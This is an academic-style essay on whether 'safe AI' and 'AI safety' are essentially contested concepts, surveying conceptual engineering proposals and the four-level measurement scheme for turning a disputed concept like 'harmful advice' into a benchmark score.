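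Safe AI also differs from Gallie's bowling game, in which every team needs some of each ingredient, because someone judging an AI system can leave an ingredient out altogether. Safety engineers traditionally left out discrimination, and Lin and colleagues count only unintended harm. Harding and Kirk-Giannini point out that language models produce both hate speech and bomb-making instructions because of the text they learned from. That is a good reason for researchers to study both, but an evaluator judging a finished product can still ignore one of them. Some disagreements about safe AI are therefore closer to disagreements about which ingredients to include than about how to rank them.

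### New capabilities

Older machines hardly raised the safety problem of poor advice to people in distress. Fearnley and Habli attribute its emergence partly to concern for particular groups. A conversation that is mildly unhelpful for most people can seriously harm someone who is already unwell, and a chatbot adapts what it writes to the person using it. Safety rules already recognised vulnerable users, as toy standards do for children, but a toy can't hold a conversation with a depressed adult. Newer systems raise other problems. *The Conscience Fallacy* (2026) argues that risk extends beyond the boundary that developers draw around a model, and points to deployments in which models act through chains of tools, data sources and other models with no independent checks between them.

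Safe AI is open in Gallie's sense because what counts as acceptable risk can change along with the list of hazards. If every competing chatbot learned to advise people in distress well, users would stop putting up with one that didn't. New hazards alone would not make the concept open. Chemists keep finding new poisons without changing what "poison" means, and engineers could likewise add to their list of risks without changing what "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm" means. This openness is weak evidence of anything special about safe AI, since Väyrynen found the same openness in "painful".

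### Whether the parties answer each other

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute published an open letter asking laboratories to pause training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months. More than 30,000 people signed it. Other researchers who work on AI risks objected that the letter drew attention to speculative dangers and away from harms the industry was already causing. Both groups knew that others disputed their priorities.

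Gallie also required each side to have some appreciation of the other's criteria, and the evidence for this is mixed. Bristow and colleagues collect serious objections from both camps. Ethics criticises Alignment for assigning probabilities to catastrophes without evidence, and Alignment replies that Ethics dismisses uncontrollable AI without a sound argument. They also record dismissals, such as "pet issues" for concerns about bias and "spicy autocorrect" for language models. Vice President Harris came closer to what Gallie had in mind at the 2023 summit in Britain, when she asked whether a woman whose abusive partner threatens her with explicit deepfakes would not find that "existential for her". Wang interprets her question as "safety for whom?" Harris took a criterion that mattered to her opponents and argued that it supported her own use of "safety".

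The best numerical evidence is about co-authorship. In *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, Roytburg and Miller (2025) used keywords and then a language model to select 6,442 papers on safety or ethics from 102,329 published at twelve conferences between 2020 and 2025. They then mapped which authors had written together. Of the links between authors, 83.1% joined people in the same field, far more than when they shuffled the labels at random. 5% of the papers accounted for more than 85% of the connections between the two fields.

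This shows that the camps seldom collaborate, but Gallie's condition concerns whether they understand each other, which they can do without writing papers together. Citations would have been more relevant evidence, but Roytburg and Miller excluded them as too noisy. Their figures also suggest that the camps are less separate than the headline number implies. Of the 4,564 authors with at least two papers, 51% had published work that matched both safety and ethics keywords.

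Baldwin thought security failed this condition because scholars seldom defined it and hardly ever defended a definition against the alternatives. The neorealists ignored Wolfers's view rather than debating it. Some writers on AI safety do meet the condition, though many of the researchers whose work they are trying to classify probably don't. Harding and Kirk-Giannini set out two rival conceptions and argue against each, and Lin and colleagues explain why they want a narrower word than the one in general use.

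### The search for an exemplar

The exemplar has to be a case or tradition that everyone in the dispute accepts as a model. Safety engineering is the most natural candidate for safe AI. Fearnley and Habli note that several researchers describe AI safety as an extension or a special case of safety engineering. The field's idea of safety already informs international standards for industrial electronics and cars, and companies are putting AI into many of the products those standards cover. The British nuclear industry developed the safety case more than sixty years ago, and AI researchers now work on safety cases for advanced models. If everyone accepted this tradition, the rival conceptions would look much like Gallie's bowling teams. Someone worried about catastrophe would be extending the engineers' methods to a hazard nobody has yet seen, and someone worried about bias would be adding to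 the engineers' list of harms.

Fearnley and Habli chose safety engineering as a baseline for measuring change, partly because its practitioners broadly agree on what safety means. They did not set out to show that all parties accept its authority, and some researchers clearly don't work within it. Harding and Kirk-Giannini list research that owes little to engineering, including arguments about whether intelligent machines would seek power whatever their goals, and proposals to license models according to the computing power used in training. They add that traditional safety engineering has no analogue for harm from autonomous agents. A philosopher who works on such agents may admire safety engineering without seeing philosophy as a continuation of it.

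The other candidate for a shared exemplar is the older literature on advanced AI. Wang traces it to Norbert Wiener, a founder of cybernetics, the study of how systems use feedback to regulate themselves. In 1960 Wiener warned that machines might come to dominate people as they became more capable. Roytburg and Miller begin the modern story with Eliezer Yudkowsky and the philosopher Nick Bostrom, who both argued that a machine much more intelligent than people could end human civilisation. People who worry about catastrophe largely accept this ancestry, but researchers on present harms mostly build on work in algorithmic bias, critical theory, and science and technology studies. Some of them consider the ideas behind the older literature a corrupt ideology with roots in eugenics. Researchers on the other side reject this accusation as unfair, but the disagreement means that the older literature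 can't be an exemplar both groups share.

A single paper might meet this condition better than a whole tradition. *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, published in 2016, set much of the field's early technical agenda. Harding and Kirk-Giannini cite it in support of the broad conception because it describes the field's task as reducing harmful behaviour caused by "poor design of real-world AI systems". Roytburg and Miller say the same paper turned Bostrom's and Yudkowsky's fears into a research programme. They interpret a founding text differently, much as Gallie's teams did with the great team of the past. But both accounts concern the safety field's own history, and neither shows that researchers on bias or surveillance trace their work to this paper.

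Cybernetics might be a common ancestor. Wang traces the origins of existential risk to it, and Dobbe and colleagues, who want affected communities to have a say, write that AI safety is "rediscovering cybernetics on new ground". But that doesn't make cybernetics an authority both sides accept. Nobody arguing about the chatbot would expect to win by proving that Wiener would have agreed with them.

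A defender could ask for a more generous standard, because Gallie applied one to art. He admitted that art has several independent traditions, and thought it enough that in any intelligent discussion one can tell which tradition people are treating as their exemplar. By that standard, the exemplar for safe AI might be the long effort to make dangerous technologies safe enough to live with, from boilers to medicines and aircraft. Almost everyone accepts that airliners were made safe, but people could still disagree about whether the main achievement was the low death rate, the open investigation of accidents or the protection of people who never fly.

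This probably gives the property of being safe an exemplar, but a thin one, because it would apply equally well to the safety of ladders. It also leaves out what many people in the Alignment camp care about most, which is keeping control of machines that are more capable than their makers. No earlier technology provides an example of that.

### Two concepts under one word

When the parties share no exemplar, Gallie's test suggests that they are using one word for two concepts. Yudkowsky's request for separate names, which Albergotti reported, supports this reading.

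If everybody agreed to call the prevention of AI catastrophe "control" and decent treatment of the people AI affects "care", the research communities would still argue about funding, attention and which danger is more urgent. But nobody would need to insist that care is really a kind of control. This is good evidence that the term "AI safety" covers two concepts.

Describing the chatbot as "good on control, poor on care" is more informative than calling it safe or unsafe, but it doesn't settle whether the chatbot is safe enough to release. The company must either release it or hold it back, so people who use "safe" in this sense still have a single decision to argue about.

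*The Conscience Fallacy* draws a different distinction. It argues that what company frameworks and laws call safety is really security, because their test is whether a model stays within a boundary set by its developer. Safety, in the paper's sense, requires acceptable risk across the whole deployed system. The chatbot's refusals would then be evidence of security, and its advice to people in distress would raise a question of safety. The distinction is helpful, and the paper doesn't present it as a fixed border between disciplines. But someone who says that the boundary is not "really" what safety means is taking a side in the dispute over the word without settling it.

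### Whether the rivalry improves the work

Gallie's last condition is that competition between the rival uses plausibly helps to develop the original achievement. There are some signs that it could. Roytburg and Miller see common problems behind different vocabularies. One camp works to make automated decisions transparent to the people they affect and the other to interpret what happens inside a model, but both are trying to understand opaque systems. Each camp also criticises flaws the other might prefer to overlook, such as weak evidence for a forecast or a recommendation too vague for an engineer to carry out.

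The accurate bowling team improved because the fast team kept taking its supporters. Research communities that seldom work together may not pressure each other in that way. They compete for money and political attention, but a community can win those without improving its work. Bristow and colleagues fear that an us-against-them conflict would make everyone worse at handling the risks, as they think happened with climate change and the pandemic. Harding and Kirk-Giannini add that if safety meant only preventing future catastrophes, companies could talk about safety while resisting effective regulation.

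Nobody has compared the quality of safety work under rivalry with what it would have been under agreement. Rivalry plausibly improves the work where one side has to answer the other's criticism, for example in a safety case that both will read. It is much less plausible that rivalry improves the field as a whole.

### If everyone agreed on the facts

Much of the disagreement may be about facts. Bristow and colleagues say that the camps' disagreement over the likelihood of uncontrollable AI is arguably one of their root differences, and that it leads to other disputes, including how to divide resources and how much regulation is proportionate. But they also hold that the camps have different values regardless of how likely they think a catastrophe is.

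Invented numbers can help separate the two kinds of disagreement. Suppose the chatbot's poor advice leads to ten deaths a year. A rival product gives excellent advice but sometimes helps with weapons, which might contribute to an attack that kills 10,000 people. Maya puts the chance of such an attack at one in 10,000 each year, or an average of one death a year, so she concludes that the rival product is safer. Tom puts the chance at one in 100, or an average of 100 deaths a year, so he prefers the original chatbot. They disagree about the probability of an attack, but they may mean exactly the same thing by "safe".

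Now suppose that new evidence persuades both of them that the chance is one in 1,000. Each product then causes ten deaths a year on average. Maya may still say that the original chatbot is less safe, because the people it fails were already badly off and had turned to it for help. Tom may think that one attack that kills 10,000 people is worse than 10,000 separate deaths. A colleague might refuse to count the attack at all, arguing that a criminal would be responsible and that it is therefore a matter of security. More evidence about either product would not settle these disagreements.

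A critic could say that they now disagree about morality, not about the concept of safety. But that line is hard to draw when the definition of safety includes the word "unacceptable". They also still disagree about which product is safer, and each can give reasons that the others understand.

How far people can disagree in this way depends on the facts. If the chance of an attack were one in two, almost nobody would call the rival product safer, and if it were zero, almost nobody would prefer the original chatbot. Rival conceptions matter most between these extremes. Bristow and colleagues infer lasting differences in values from what the camps have published. They did not test whether people keep their priorities when they change their minds about the probabilities, and people who came to believe that a catastrophe was likely and close might well change their priorities too.

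### Safety as a boundary object

Wang argues that the word "safety" persists because it helps people cooperate. On this reading, AI safety is a boundary object, a term from the sociology of science for something that different communities can share without agreeing on a precise definition. President Biden's 2023 executive order on AI put civil rights, disruption to jobs and biosecurity under the heading of safety, so officials who cared about only one of these could support the same document.

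The idea of a boundary object fits the government documents better than Gallie's theory does. A boundary object needs no exemplar, and its users needn't believe that their own use is the only proper one. They only need to set their differences aside long enough to get something done. Wang also describes a drawback. American restrictions on selling advanced chips to China were mostly about competition, but they could also pass as a safety measure because they limit who can build the most capable systems. If the rivalry itself raises the risk of catastrophe, a shared vocabulary of safety makes the trade-off between competition and safety harder to see.

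The two accounts describe different situations, and the same word can move from one to the other. A loose understanding of "safe" is enough for writing a preamble, but when someone has to decide whether a particular chatbot is safe, the signatories discover that they meant different things by the word.

### Safety as a vague concept

Dobbe and colleagues see vagueness as the underlying problem. They illustrate it with the puzzle of the heap: if someone removes grains from a heap of sand one at a time, when does it stop being a heap? They distinguish three answers and find that each underlies an approach to AI.

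- There is an exact boundary, but nobody knows where it is. Researchers who think this way about human values try to learn people's preferences from their behaviour.
- There is no fact about where the boundary lies, because the world can be described in endlessly many ways. People who think that values are similarly varied often respond by refusing a system outright, as some critics of facial recognition do.
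- The boundary is wherever a community's use of language puts it. Researchers on fairness accordingly offer many definitions and tools for different settings.

Dobbe and colleagues think that each answer covers only part of the problem and that mathematics alone cannot cover the rest. Developers need to give affected people ways to object and to help set the criteria. An earlier version, *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence* (2019), used a case study to show that people who all want a safe system may differ on whether safety means protection, robustness or resilience.

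This example shows that Dobbe and colleagues use "vagueness" more broadly than usual. How many bad replies in a thousand make the chatbot unsafe is like the question of how many grains make a heap, and a committee could answer it by picking a number. That wouldn't settle whether bad advice should count at all, which is the kind of question Gallie was interested in. Dobbe and colleagues propose that every AI system needs a consensus definition of what it would mean for that system to be safe. This may still be right for both kinds of question, since people can agree on a definition for a particular hospital tool while continuing to disagree about safety in general.

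### Safety as a poorly explained concept

Baldwin concluded that "security" was confused or "inadequately explicated" rather than essentially contested. In his view, people who argued over whether crime or the environment was a matter of national security were mostly arguing about policy. They disagreed about which things to protect and how serious the threats were, but presented this as a disagreement about a concept. He also objected to scholars using essential contestedness as an excuse not to define their terms. Welch later agreed in *Security* that scholars had contested the word too much and theorised it too little.

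Baldwin changed Wolfers's definition of security from "the absence of threats to acquired values" to "a low probability of damage to acquired values". The new wording accounts for threats like earthquakes, which building codes can't prevent but can make less likely to damage what people have. He then asked anyone who uses the word to say whose security they mean and which values it protects. For most purposes, they should also say how much security they want and from what threats. To compare policies, they also need to specify the means, the cost and the time period.

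This works very well for the chatbot. We can say that the chatbot is unlikely to help a stranger attack the public but fairly likely to worsen the health of users in distress. People from either camp can accept both statements, and neither uses the word "safe", so much of the apparent dispute over the concept disappears. When a published claim about safe AI leaves out this information, readers have to guess what it means.

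But Baldwin was writing mainly for scholars, who can choose whichever specification suits their research question. A regulator can't only study public attacks and users in distress separately. It eventually has to allow or forbid the chatbot, and so decide how much each risk matters. Baldwin advised asking how much a little more of each value is worth, rather than which value comes first. That is sensible, but it assumes that people can agree on how much of one value to give up for more of another, and Maya and Tom couldn't.

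### A verdict for each use

"Safe AI", as a property of a system in use, is contestable, and informed people do contest it, but calling it essentially contested in Gallie's full sense overstates the case. Its only widely accepted exemplar has too little content to show that everyone has the same achievement in mind, and many disputes end once people specify the use, the users and the threat. Some disagreement would remain even then, because people who accept the same facts can reasonably weigh the harms differently when they have to reach a single decision.

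"AI safety", as the name of a field, has a weaker claim to being essentially contested. The dispute over it resembles Evnine's fight over the family silver, since the name brings grants, institutes and invitations to advise ministers. But his rival Christians claim to be heirs of the same tradition, whereas many researchers on bias and accountability have their own tradition and name. The argument over the label is mostly due to ambiguity and competing interests. Harding and Kirk-Giannini may be right that one broad field would do more good than two, but that is a reason to merge the fields and doesn't show that they already share a concept.

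Narrow terms such as "refuses bomb-making requests" are not essentially contested. They don't necessarily praise a model, since a company that sells software to quarry engineers may want one that discusses explosives. They do have borderline cases. A model might explain to a history student how a famous bomb worked but leave out the quantities, and two raters could disagree about whether it refused. The evaluator can settle that with a written rule, such as counting any reply without usable instructions as a refusal.

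## Whether conceptual engineering can supply a working definition

An evaluator can define "refusal" with a written rule because hardly anyone outside the test cares how it is defined, but many people care how "safe" is defined. Philosophers who practise conceptual engineering assess concepts and try to improve them, instead of only describing how people use them. They say what a concept is for, compare possible revisions by how well each would serve that purpose, and propose the best one. In *The Concept of Democracy*, Cappelen (2023) adds a last stage, getting people to adopt the proposal.

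### Carnap and Haslanger

The philosopher Rudolf Carnap called his version of conceptual engineering explication. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Methodology* describes it as replacing a somewhat unclear concept with a more exact one. A philosopher first uses examples to pick out which use of the old concept needs sharpening. The new concept should also be more fruitful for theory, similar enough to the old one to do its job, and as simple as those aims allow. Similarity can give way to fruitfulness, as when biologists found it useful to stop counting whales as fish, although the everyday concept had included them.

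Carnap's own work on confirmation shows what this can achieve. When scientists say that evidence "confirms" a hypothesis, they may mean that it makes the hypothesis probable, so that P(H | E), the probability of hypothesis H given evidence E, is above some threshold. Or they may mean only that it makes the hypothesis more probable than it was, so that P(H | E) > P(H). If a positive test raises the chance that a patient has a rare disease from one in 1,000 to one in 50, it confirms the diagnosis only in the second sense. Carl Hempel had combined several plausible assumptions about confirmation and derived the absurd result that every hypothesis confirms every other. Carnap removed the paradox by showing that some of the assumptions were about one sense and some about the other.

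"Safe" is similarly ambiguous. A company that calls its new model safe may mean that the risk is below some limit, or only that it is lower than the last model's, in which case it could still be too high.

Carnap's criteria are mostly theoretical. Haslanger (2000) added moral and political ones in *Gender and Race*. She distinguished between asking what we mean by a word, what our use of it actually tracks, and what the point of having the concept is. Philosophers now usually call the last project ameliorative inquiry. Haslanger wanted concepts that would be "effective tools in the fight against injustice", so she defined gender by people's position in a social hierarchy rather than by their bodies. She did not claim that this was the only acceptable definition, since people with other concerns might need a different one. On Carnap's method too, one explication can serve a purpose better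 than another, but none is simply correct.

### What Harding and Kirk-Giannini want the concept for

Harding and Kirk-Giannini use both kinds of criterion to argue for their wide definition of the field as research that aims to reduce harms from AI. They say a good concept of AI safety should explain why the field's central research programmes belong together, and should help to reduce the harms that AI systems cause. They think a concept affects people indirectly, through funders who use it to decide which projects to support and governments that use it to decide whom to consult.

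"What Is AI Safety? What Do We Want It to Be?" compares its definition of AI safety with two narrower ones. One limits the field to catastrophic harms from future systems, and the other limits it to work that uses the methods of safety engineering.

Neither the catastrophe definition nor the engineering definition, they argue, explains what unites the field. Most technical work in AI safety consists of experiments on existing models. Researchers who study how a model reacts to hostile inputs, or what happens inside it, seldom need to assume anything about catastrophe. A definition limited to catastrophe would therefore leave out much of what people already regard as AI safety. The engineering definition would leave out philosophical work on whether intelligent machines would seek power. A definition wider than harm reduction would fail because the projects it included would have nothing in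 common.

Harding and Kirk-Giannini test the practical purpose by imagining three research communities. The first ranks projects and experts only by how much they can be expected to reduce harm from AI. The second counts only catastrophic harm from future systems, and the third considers only projects that use engineering methods. They conclude that the second and third would reduce harm less effectively than the first, because each would automatically pass over some useful work. They also worry about gatekeeping. Two teams might run nearly the same experiment on a current model, but if the field were only about future catastrophe, a team would have to claim that its result will carry over to more advanced systems for the work to count. The people most likely to make that claim are those who already believe that catastrophe is the main concern.

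Harding and Kirk-Giannini argue that the wide community would still put catastrophic risks first if work on them did the most to reduce harm, though it wouldn't do so automatically. They are answering the possible objection that it would neglect catastrophe. They want laboratories to stop keeping separate "ethics" and "safety" teams, and conferences to accept work on both kinds of harm.

Besides questions of power and justice, even this wide field leaves out work on transparency for its own sake and work on AI that would help people flourish, for example through new forms of political representation. A more important exclusion appears in a footnote. According to the footnote, AI safety research largely takes for granted that some outcome is harmful and that researchers can measure whether it occurs, and work that challenges those assumptions often falls outside the field. So a philosopher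 who asks whether low mood after a conversation with a chatbot is a harm may not be doing AI safety research, even though a benchmark builder needs an answer to that question.

### Whether the purposes take a side

The choice of practical purpose nearly settles the conclusion. If the concept is meant to help reduce harms of every kind, a field that aims to do that will look best. Someone who thinks extinction matters far more than anything else would choose a different purpose, such as making a catastrophe less likely. They could then run the same comparison and worry that the wide community would devote too many resources to other things.

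Harding and Kirk-Giannini have an argument that might persuade this person. They think researchers with broader social expertise would produce new ideas about the whole range of risks, including catastrophic ones. If so, the wide field would do better even at preventing catastrophe. This factual claim may be true, but they offer it as plausible and give no evidence from fields that have broadened or narrowed.

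The comparison also assumes that a community always picks the best project, in which case it can't do worse by choosing from a longer list. Real funders make mistakes, and may make fewer when they specialise. A charity that funds only malaria research passes over good work on tuberculosis, but its staff know a lot about malaria, and it isn't obvious that they would save more lives if they had to consider every disease.

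Ranking projects by how much harm they prevent also requires a way to compare harms. Maya and Tom, who agreed on the facts about two chatbots but disagreed about which was safer, would rank research projects differently too. Harding and Kirk-Giannini suspect that work on catastrophe will turn out not to have more merit than other work. They may be right, but nobody could show this without deciding how much a small chance of a very large harm should count.

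The method is still useful because Harding and Kirk-Giannini state their purposes, which lets an opponent see where to disagree. But they defined AI safety as a field, and a benchmark builder needs a definition of safety as a property.

### Habli's definition in a hospital

Habli defines that property as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm caused by the use of AI". Suppose a hospital wants an AI tool to read chest X-rays at night, when it has no radiologist on duty. The word "use" helps by focusing the evaluation on this tool in this hospital at night, and on the doctors who will act on its readings. Three other parts of the definition are still open to dispute.

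Habli says that anyone judging whether a risk is unacceptable has to ask to whom, and given what else. Suppose the tool misses five collapsed lungs in every 100, and a radiologist would miss two. A doctor who compares the tool with a radiologist may find the risk unacceptable. A patient who arrives at 2 a.m. may agree with the doctor about the error rate but gladly accept the risk, because otherwise nobody would look at the scan until 8 a.m. Habli warns against using clinicians' past performance as the main standard for medical AI, because it may not suit a new situation, but he doesn't say which comparison the hospital should use instead.

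The word "harm" leaves open which injuries to count and how to trade them off. If the developers set the tool to flag more scans, it will miss fewer collapsed lungs but send more healthy people for further tests, which cost money and frighten them. If it misses more cases in women than in men, some people will count the inequality itself as a harm, while others will count only the missed cases. Habli lists many harms and wants people to address them together, so that a measure against one doesn't make an existing inequality worse, but the definition contains no weights for doing this.

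People who know everything that happened in an accident can still disagree about what "caused" it. Suppose a tired junior doctor accepts a wrong reading from an AI tool and sends a patient home. The manufacturer will say that the doctor made the decision. The doctor may say that the hospital cut its night staff because it had bought the tool. Habli wants a broad view of causation that runs from the collection of training data to how people use the product, and he mentions overreliance on technology to cover staff shortages as part of the context. On his view, the tool contributed to the harm. An evaluator who counted only harms the tool caused without a human in between would record almost none, since a doctor always acts last.

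Even if everyone settled these questions, they could rarely be certain that a system was free from unacceptable risk. Habli says developers should state how confident they are and why, so somebody also has to decide how much confidence is enough.

The definition is therefore more useful as a list of questions than as a rule for scoring. Some of the questions are factual, such as how many lungs the tool misses. Others require a decision, which is why Habli wants the people exposed to the risk to have a say.

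### One revised definition

The most ambitious strategy is to persuade everyone to use a single improved definition, such as Habli's for AI safety as a property or Harding and Kirk-Giannini's for AI safety as a field. This would make published claims much easier to compare.

A working definition would also have to serve several purposes. Veit and Browning (2026) distinguish conceptual engineering for scientific purposes from that for moral ones, and use health and animal welfare to show that the two can make conflicting demands on a concept. They add that the concept becomes stronger where the demands agree. Engineers who track AI safety over several years want a stable, measurable concept, but citizens who want to know which risks they should accept need one that responds to new kinds of harm. Adding harms to Habli's list therefore makes it more useful to citizens but harder for engineers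 to use.

The philosopher Peter Strawson made the best-known objection to Carnap's method. He argued that replacing a concept with a more exact one changes the subject instead of solving the original problem. Carnap replied that many philosophical problems come from imprecise language and should disappear when stated precisely. This reply works for Hempel's paradox, but not for a laboratory that defines "safe" as "refuses 99% of the requests on our list", because people still don't know whether the model might hurt them.

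Some revisions do stay on the subject. Haslanger suggests that a theorist may keep an ordinary word if its central functions remain the same, for example if it still helps to organise or explain the main things people used it to describe. Habli's definition meets this condition, because people who call a machine unsafe are usually complaining about a risk they think nobody should have to run. Brun, in *Re-Engineering Contested Concepts*, doubts that rival theories of democracy share the fixed core that the usual distinction between a concept and its conceptions assumes. He proposes a shared starting point instead, made up of ordinary uses of the word and commitments that both sides accept. Two people could likewise agree that a model which guides a novice through making a nerve agent is unsafe, then revise their definitions in different directions and still be working on the same problem.

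### Several labelled terms

In *Verbal Disputes*, Chalmers would rather separate the senses of a troublesome word than revise its meaning. In a purely verbal dispute, people agree about the relevant facts and differ only over language. His opening example, from William James, is a dispute about a man who walks round a tree while a squirrel on the trunk keeps moving so that the tree stays between them. People disagree about whether the man goes round the squirrel. He does if "go round" means passing to the north, east, south and west of it, but not if it means passing in front of it, beside it and behind it. Distinguishing these two senses resolves the dispute.

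Chalmers recommends banning the disputed word and seeing whether the parties can still state a disagreement. They can also use subscripts to separate its meanings. For example, a model could be called safe₁ if it is very unlikely to help anyone carry out a mass killing, and safe₂ if it is very unlikely to worsen its users' health. Two evaluators arguing about whether a chatbot is safe may find that they both consider it safe₁ but not safe₂. If they also agree about what the company should do, their dispute was verbal. If one would release the chatbot and the other wouldn't, that is their real disagreement, and they can now discuss it without arguing about a word. The labels "control" and "care" served the same purpose for the two research communities.

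Chalmers thinks that very little depends on which of the two is really safety, unless one is interested in the language itself. He would ask instead what we want the concept to do, and he expects that different properties will often be best at different jobs. But he makes an exception for words that carry legal consequences or strong associations, such as "torture" and "terrorism". It can matter a great deal whether a community applies these words to an act, even after a philosopher has separated their senses. "Safe" is surely another such word, because if a law lets hospitals buy only safe systems, companies will care very much which sense the court uses.

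Researchers also use the labels inconsistently. Harding and Kirk-Giannini found that one researcher, who wrote a well-known introduction to the subject, seemed to use "AGI safety" (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence) for the whole field rather than just the part that deals with very advanced systems. Another used "AI safety" and "AGI safety" interchangeably. Harding and Kirk-Giannini also object to a separate discipline for existential risk, whatever its name, because it would divide research that belongs together. Their objection is to splitting up researchers, so it doesn't count against reporting two properties of a chatbot separately.

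A more basic difficulty is that the new terms contain words people can dispute, such as "worsen" and "health". Chalmers advises repeating the procedure until the parties reach common ground, but he admits an exception for cases where people run out of vocabulary. In a language whose only moral word was "good", banning that word would leave people unable to state a real moral disagreement. English has more moral words, but an argument about the chatbot could run into a similar problem. After the parties have given up "safe", "acceptable" and "tolerable", they may still disagree about whether the company *should* release it, and introducing more terms won't resolve that.

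### A definition for one job

People can also stipulate a meaning for a single purpose and leave the general question open. Habli's example of a hazard is misreading a "slow down" sign in fog. For the approval of one sign-reading system, a road authority could define "safe" as misreading fewer than one sign in 100,000 when visibility is at least 50 metres. The numbers are invented, but engineers could test a system against them, and a company that failed would know why. This is a formal version of the negotiated standards that Väyrynen found in ordinary disputes about words like "spicy".

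Cappelen proposes some conditions for a useful stipulation. The new meaning should apply to many of the same things as the old one, fit into the sentences where people normally use the word, and leave no large gaps. Redefining "fish" to mean pancakes would obviously fail, but so would redefining it to mean fish in the North Sea, because nobody could understand the new definition without already knowing what a fish is. A developer who defines "safe AI" as AI that is safe against requests for chemical weapons makes the same mistake. It would be clearer to call the model "resistant to chemical misuse".

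The main drawback is that a definition made for one use may not suit another. The road authority's definition doesn't cover snow, and it offers little help with a general-purpose model whose developers have named no particular use. Yet people can easily repeat the word "safe" without the definition. Cappelen gives the example of an encyclopedia article by the political philosopher Thomas Christiano, who defines "democracy" as a method of group decision-making with a certain kind of equality among the participants. Christiano then reports Plato's criticisms of democracy, although Plato wasn't using that definition. Similarly, a reader who sees that an authority has declared a car's software "safe" is unlikely to know that the authority was referring only to how the software handles signs in fog.

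How much this matters depends on who else uses the word. Cappelen observes that physicists can define "mass" as they like because ordinary usage doesn't influence theirs. Doctors have to explain their conclusions to patients, so a private vocabulary would cause trouble. People who evaluate AI are in the same position as doctors. Cappelen also warns of "normative sneak", in which a theorist builds a value into a descriptive word, as if one defined a philosopher as a kind person who does philosophy. With "safe", the reverse can happen, because a company can define the word by a narrow test result and still benefit from the approval that people attach to it.

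### Dropping the word

Cappelen asks anyone who offers a new definition of "democracy" why they want to keep the word. Christiano, for example, could have written "equality-based decision-making" and avoided the confusion. Cappelen thinks that in most contexts people should stop using "democracy" and "democratic". He argues that the words are probably meaningless or don't match what their users want to talk about, that they produce endless verbal disputes, and that we have better terms. A person may also give up a word only in some settings. Abandoning words has precedents. Anthropologists have almost stopped calling societies "primitive", and when a barrister at one of Oscar Wilde's trials pressed him on whether a story was blasphemous, Wilde answered that "blasphemous" was "not a word of mine".

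The British institute came close to this policy with its original plan not to designate any system "safe", though it could still report what a model had done in a test. This seems clearly right for technical reports. A sentence such as "the model gave usable instructions in three of 200 attempts" contains more information than "the model is safe", and people with different conceptions of safety can all use it.

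Doing without the word "safety" is harder elsewhere. A school choosing a tutoring program can't do much with 40 separate findings, and a parent who wants to complain needs a short word for what is wrong. Replacement words can also change the topic. Putting "security" in the British institute's name made its narrower remit sound natural, though it didn't cause the government's decision to leave out bias.

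Philosophers have also challenged Cappelen's argument about the word "democracy" itself. *Keep using “democracy” in political theory* (2025) disputes it as it applies to political theorists. Kazankov argues that a mismatch between what a word refers to and what its users want it to refer to justifies abandoning the word only under fairly demanding conditions. "Safe" probably doesn't meet those conditions, because its users mostly want to talk about risks that people shouldn't have to run, and the word roughly picks those out.

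Cappelen is more convincing when he makes the same complaint about democracy that Baldwin made about security, and says that theorists use Gallie's paper as a "comfort blanket". Even people who expect part of the dispute about safe AI to last have good reason to define their terms.

### Who gets to decide

All four strategies depend on other people accepting them. Queloz (2022), in *Function-Based Conceptual Engineering and the Authority Problem*, asks why anyone should accept a concept because an engineer recommends it. Greater precision is a good reason for people who already want precision, such as scientists building a theory. In other contexts, he argues, engineers must consider what a concept does for the people who use it. A patient has no use for an exact definition of a safe X-ray reader unless it captures something the patient cares about.

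People may also have good reasons to resist a new definition. *Rational Conceptual Conflict and the Implementation Problem* points out that conceptual engineers often work in areas where others have an incentive to obstruct them. A company whose model does well on weapons safety tests and badly on mental health ones will prefer a definition that covers only weapons, while a mental health charity will prefer a wider one, and each can describe its preferred definition as clearer.

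*Conceptual Engineering and the Politics of Implementation* (Queloz and Bieber, 2022) argues that even an institution powerful enough to impose a new definition often shouldn't. Some professions need everyone to use the same technical terms, so it makes sense to give somebody the power to enforce them. Pilots and air traffic controllers, for example, must mean the same thing by "cleared to land". In public life, though, Queloz and Bieber think that liberal and democratic principles favour keeping conceptual change difficult by default. The case of AI supports them, because a ministry or laboratory that could fix what the public means by "safe" could answer its critics by changing the definition.

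Under Haslanger's political condition, whether a theorist may take over an ordinary word depends partly on whether the goals are acceptable, what effects the change will have and who is speaking to whom. A definition of AI safety therefore deserves more suspicion when it comes from the company that sells the product than when it comes from a body that includes the people at risk.

The hospital can meet these conditions fairly well. Its board could bring in doctors and patients, and agree that for the next year a safe X-ray reader is one that misses no more than five collapsed lungs in 100, works equally well for women and men, and never delays a scan that a radiologist could have read. Everyone would know who had chosen the definition, what it was for and when they could change it. The developer of a general-purpose model has no comparable group, because its users live under different governments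 and want the model for thousands of different things.

Even in the hospital, a patient can accept that the tool meets the board's definition and still call it unsafe because she thinks five missed lung cases are too many. She understands the definition but thinks the board should have chosen a lower number, and she may persuade it to do so next year.

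## How a disputed concept becomes a benchmark score

The patient who thinks five missed cases are too many objects to the board's definition. She might instead accept the definition and doubt the test, perhaps because the hospital tried the tool only on clear scans. Wallach, Desai and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating Generative AI Systems is a Social Science Measurement Challenge*, keep these complaints apart with a scheme they adapt from the political scientists Robert Adcock and David Collier. It has four levels:

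- the background concept, which is everything people mean by a word;
- the systematized concept, which is the explicit definition someone chooses for one measurement;
- the instrument, which is the procedure for applying that definition;
- the measurements, which for a benchmark are the scores.

People can argue about whether the definition captures the right thing, or about whether the instrument follows the definition. Wallach and colleagues use the example of text that demeans social groups, but their scheme works equally well for a benchmark that measures "harmful advice" from a chatbot.

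### Four levels of "harmful advice"

People call many things harmful advice, including a wrong drug dose, a reckless investment tip, encouragement to self-harm and instructions for hurting someone else. The background concept consists of what people already mean by the term, so nobody decides what belongs to it. But whoever pays for the benchmark decides that it will measure harmful advice. A funder worried mainly about catastrophe might have asked for a test of dangerous capabilities instead, and then nobody would have collected messages from people in distress.

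Suppose the builder narrows the concept to health advice for the person asking. A reply is harmful if it recommends something likely to make the person's condition worse, or if it fails to suggest urgent help when the message contains a sign that a doctor would treat as urgent. Wallach and colleagues use the term "indicators" for the variables that an evaluator records. This definition has two indicators, and either is enough to make a reply harmful. A chatbot that recommends a productivity app to someone who has stopped eating probably passes the first but fails the second.

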